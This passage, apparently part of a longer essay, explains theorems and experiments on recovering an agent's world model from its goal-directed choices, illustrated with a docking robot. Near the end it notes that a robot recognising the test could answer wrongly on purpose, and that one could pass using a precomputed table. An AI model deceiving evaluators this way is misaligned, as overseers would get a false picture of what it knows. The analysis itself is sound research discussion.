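The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

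An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would recharge and resume its inspection 73 times in 100, a robot with a δ of 0.10 has to do so at least 66 times.

To learn how likely docking is to recharge the battery, the engineer tells the robot to dock 20 times and lets its first move decide which of two goals it must meet. If it turns left, at most r of the dockings must recharge it, and if it turns right, more than r must. The robot can't influence how often docking works, so it should choose the goal it is more likely to meet. If the true rate is 0.90, the chance that more than 17 dockings recharge it is 0.68, and the chance that more than 18 do is 0.39. An ideal robot therefore turns right when r is 17 and left when r is 18, and the engineer concludes that docking works about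 18 times in 20.

Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities. For goals of depth n, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each docking adds two subgoals, getting into position and getting the required result, and the first move adds one more. So 20 dockings give a depth of 41. For P = 0.90, the limits are:

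| Failure rate δ | 20 dockings (n = 41) | 100 dockings (n = 201) | 400 dockings (n = 801) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have learned a lot if its failure rate doesn't rise on very long goals. But the test is a poor way to check for rare dangers, because an agent can pass it without learning about them. If docking starts a fire once in 100 times, the error limit for a δ of 0.10 and 100 dockings is about 0.01, as large as the probability of a fire, so the robot could pass while acting as if fires never happened.

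Agents that care only about the next moment can avoid learning the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it is optimal. A robot whose only goal is to be docked after its next move needs to know which move is best, but not how often that move works. The theorem covers agents that can handle many different goals with several steps, so it does not rule out the simple robots that Brooks built without a central model.

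### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors include the following:

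| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 200 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Longer goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, because questioning an agent can't recover what it hasn't learned. The smallest errors also seem to come from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An agent that estimates a probability of 0.20 by counting results in 100 trials will typically be off by about 0.03.

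Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average, which is encouraging since no real agent is good at everything.

However, these agents already contained explicit models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training and used them to plan. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover an existing model from behavior. The theorem implies that an agent trained without an explicit model would also contain one if it were capable enough, but the experiment didn't test this.

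### Transition probabilities and causal arrows

The recovered model contains less causal information than a causal graph. Its transition probabilities describe how the agent's actions affect the next state, but not how variables within the same state affect one another.

If the robot can't operate the corridor lights, the same transition probabilities could fit both a building where the staff unplug the dock and one where the lights overload the circuit. An ideal robot would pursue every goal in the same way in both buildings, so changing its goals would never reveal which explanation it had learned, if any. The difference would matter once someone else switched off the lights.

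Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An engineer who plans to move the robot to another building therefore needs the 2024 kind of test, in which she changes the environment. If the robot can switch off the lights itself, doing so is one of its actions, and the transition probabilities cover the effect.

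### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. The proof fails at one half because an agent that tossed a coin whenever it had two options would still have at least half the best possible chance of success, and a tester would learn nothing from its choices.

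Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The engineer can ask the robot to choose between a run of successful dockings and a single failed one. If the true success rate is 0.90, the chance of 21 successes in a row is 0.109, slightly more than the 0.10 chance of a failure, and the chance of 22 in a row is 0.098, slightly less. If an ideal robot chooses the run when it is 21 dockings long but the failure when it is 22, the rate must lie between about 0.897 and 0.901. Richens and colleagues used goals of this type in their experiments. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original limit.

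Another extension covers agents that can't see everything. Even if all states look the same to an agent, a tester can infer the transition probabilities from its choices. The test goals have no time limit, so the agent can move at random until it happens to reach the right state. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it chooses the more likely option, and it may achieve the goal without noticing.

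Cifuentes acknowledges how much the result depends on the set-up. A time penalty might make it false. It also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the world. The robot has both problems, because its battery limits how long it can wander and it recognises its dock through a camera. It is still unclear how much the behaviour of such robots must reveal about their knowledge of the world.

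### What a judge cannot learn from behaviour

The guarantees depend on the agent's regret or failure rate. To measure either, the engineer needs to know how well the best possible agent would do, which usually requires a good model of the building. If she has one, she can compare it with what she recovers from the robot. If she doesn't, she can calculate a docking rate from the robot's choices but can't tell how accurate it is, so she should check it against the dock's electricity meter or test the link herself by intervening.

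A robot can also fail the test despite having good models. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly, in which case examining its internal activity might reveal knowledge that its choices don't show. And since the extraction uses only the first move for each goal, a robot that recognised the test could turn the wrong way on purpose, and the engineer would recover a false model. Detecting what a deceptive system knows, as Flint hopes to do, therefore requires more than these theorems.

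Passing doesn't show that the robot has the kind of model the chain definition requires. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" in many ways, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what it knows.

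A robot could pass the test perfectly by looking up prepared answers in a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. If the engineer asks 200 questions about each, a manufacturer could work out the 400,000 answers in advance and store them in the robot with a list of routes between the states. The engineer could then use the robot's answers to calculate that docking works 90 times in 100.

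But the robot couldn't look up that 0.90. The number would be metaknowledge for the engineer and not for the robot. The robot would have no separate charging link to compare with a threshold θ, so under the stricter reading of the chain definition, its knowledge would be ungrounded. If the dock became less reliable, the robot would keep giving the same answers.

The engineer could test for this by quietly making the dock less reliable and watching whether the robot starts calling the caretaker. If it never does, it probably isn't keeping track of how well docking works. If it does, it may have lowered its estimate for the charging link, or it may have learned a new habit from repeated failures without representing the link. Its behaviour could be the same either way, so she would have to look inside the controller to find out whether the robot keeps a record of its own reliability.
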